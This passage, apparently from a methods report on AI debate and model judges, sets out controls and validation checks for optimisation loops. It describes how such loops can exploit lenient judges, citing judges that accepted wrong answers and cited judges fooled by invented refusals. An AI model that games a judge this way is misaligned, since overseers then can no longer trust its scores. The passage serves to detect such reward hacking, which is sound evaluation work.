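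Limiting what the audit reveals is a simpler protection, based on another argument by Dwork and colleagues. Suppose an auditor reports only "continue" or "stop" at ten checkpoints, and the run ends at the first "stop". There are only 11 possible histories, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 11 times what it would be with fresh labels. For 1,000 labels and an error of more than 6 points, Hoeffding's inequality puts that chance at no more than 0.15% with fresh labels, and so at no more than 1.6% here. This protection is lost if the developers see the exact scores and adjust the loop after each one. In either case, the sealed set should stay sealed, because its value comes from having influenced no decisions.

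### Which controls isolate the effect of debate

A sealed test can show that the final system is better without showing that debate caused the improvement. To find out whether debate was the cause, the team has to repeat the loop with one part changed at a time and score every version on the same held-out questions.

| Control | What changes | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | A coin toss picks the winner, and all else stays the same | Whether rewriting or repeated selection explains the gain |
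| Single-pass judge with equal compute | Several independent verdicts replace the debate | Whether the gain comes from more model calls |
| Majority voting | The most common answer among an equal number of samples becomes the label | Whether argument adds anything to repetition |
| Judge from another family | A different developer's model gives the verdicts | How far self-preference and shared errors affect the result |
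| Gold reward | Ground truth replaces the judge | How much this loop could achieve with a perfect judge |

The random control is the easiest to run and perhaps the most neglected. Elo ratings rise even when coin flips decide every debate, so only a comparison on held-out questions can show that the verdicts mattered. In a prompt search, this control should keep the debate transcript so that only the verdict changes. In a training loop, each answer would get a random reward.

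Majority voting works only where answers can match exactly, which rules it out for most writing. The shop could instead have several single-pass judges vote, which would also provide a control that uses as much compute as the debate.

The team can run the whole loop with the judge from another model family, or have that judge rescore the finished outputs. If it rejects outputs that the original judge accepted, that is a clear warning. Its approval is weaker evidence, because judges from other families also accepted Zhou's wrong answers.

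The gold-reward control needs labelled training questions, so a team may have to run it on a smaller or related task. In Wang's study, the 0.5B policy also failed to progress when correct answers supplied the reward, so its failure could not be attributed to the judges. The accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose early in training under this control too, which meant that the rise was not a sign of the policy exploiting a judge.

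The loop needs several runs with debate and several without, because the random seed alone can determine whether a loop inflates the judge's verdicts, as it did in Zhou's runs with Gemma. A single run of each could easily have shown a difference, in either direction, that had nothing to do with debate.

### Validating on tasks with answers

The developers most interested in debate often lack ground truth for the task they care about. A common plan is to validate the loop on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers, and then use it for essays, advice or customer service. This assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to the new task, that the optimiser will find no easier ways to exploit the judge there, and that the critic will be as useful. It also assumes that the new task has right answers, which questions of taste often lack.

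A judge's error rates on one task do not reliably predict its error rates on another, even when both tasks have known answers. In Zhou's experiments, training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts left a gap of 74 points on grade-school maths when the model had to answer without reasoning. The gap was only 9 points on a related set of problems where the model could reason, and −4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Much of this variation follows from the model's starting accuracy, which was 21%, 84% and 89% respectively. A judge can still be lenient when the gap is small. In the second case, it ended up accepting 54% of the wrong answers. Validating the loop only on TruthfulQA would have given little warning of the 74-point gap.

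The critic was also more useful on the grid puzzles than on code, where its claims were harder to check and it made more false objections. The judge would have even less to check, and perhaps nothing, if the critic complained that an apology sounded insincere. Elasky and colleagues therefore describe transfer to tasks without programmatic checks as a hypothesis that needs further work.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, invented refusals fooled the judges. An audit on maths problems would probably have missed this, because a program that compares final answers gives a refusal no credit.

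A team can test part of the plan before relying on it by calibrating the judge on code, using those error rates to estimate accuracy on puzzles, and comparing the estimate with the answer key. If this correction for the judge's errors fails between two tasks with answers, the team has no good reason to trust it on a task without them. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because code and puzzles resemble each other more than either resembles a task without an answer key, such as writing a letter to an unhappy customer.

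The better evidence comes from the target task, even if labels cover only part of it. The shop can check refund deadlines and order details in its real replies. It can also take 200 staff-approved replies, insert one fault in each, such as a promise that the policy forbids, and count how many the judge still accepts. This gives a false-positive rate only for the faults somebody thought to insert. An optimisation loop will favour faults the judge overlooks, so the true rate after a long run is likely to be higher.

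For tone and helpfulness, people still have to mark a sample. The alternative annotator test can show whether the judge could replace one of them, but only for the outputs in the sample. The shop would have to repeat the test on fresh replies at each checkpoint, because a judge that agreed with staff about last month's replies may not agree with them about replies optimised to score well with it.
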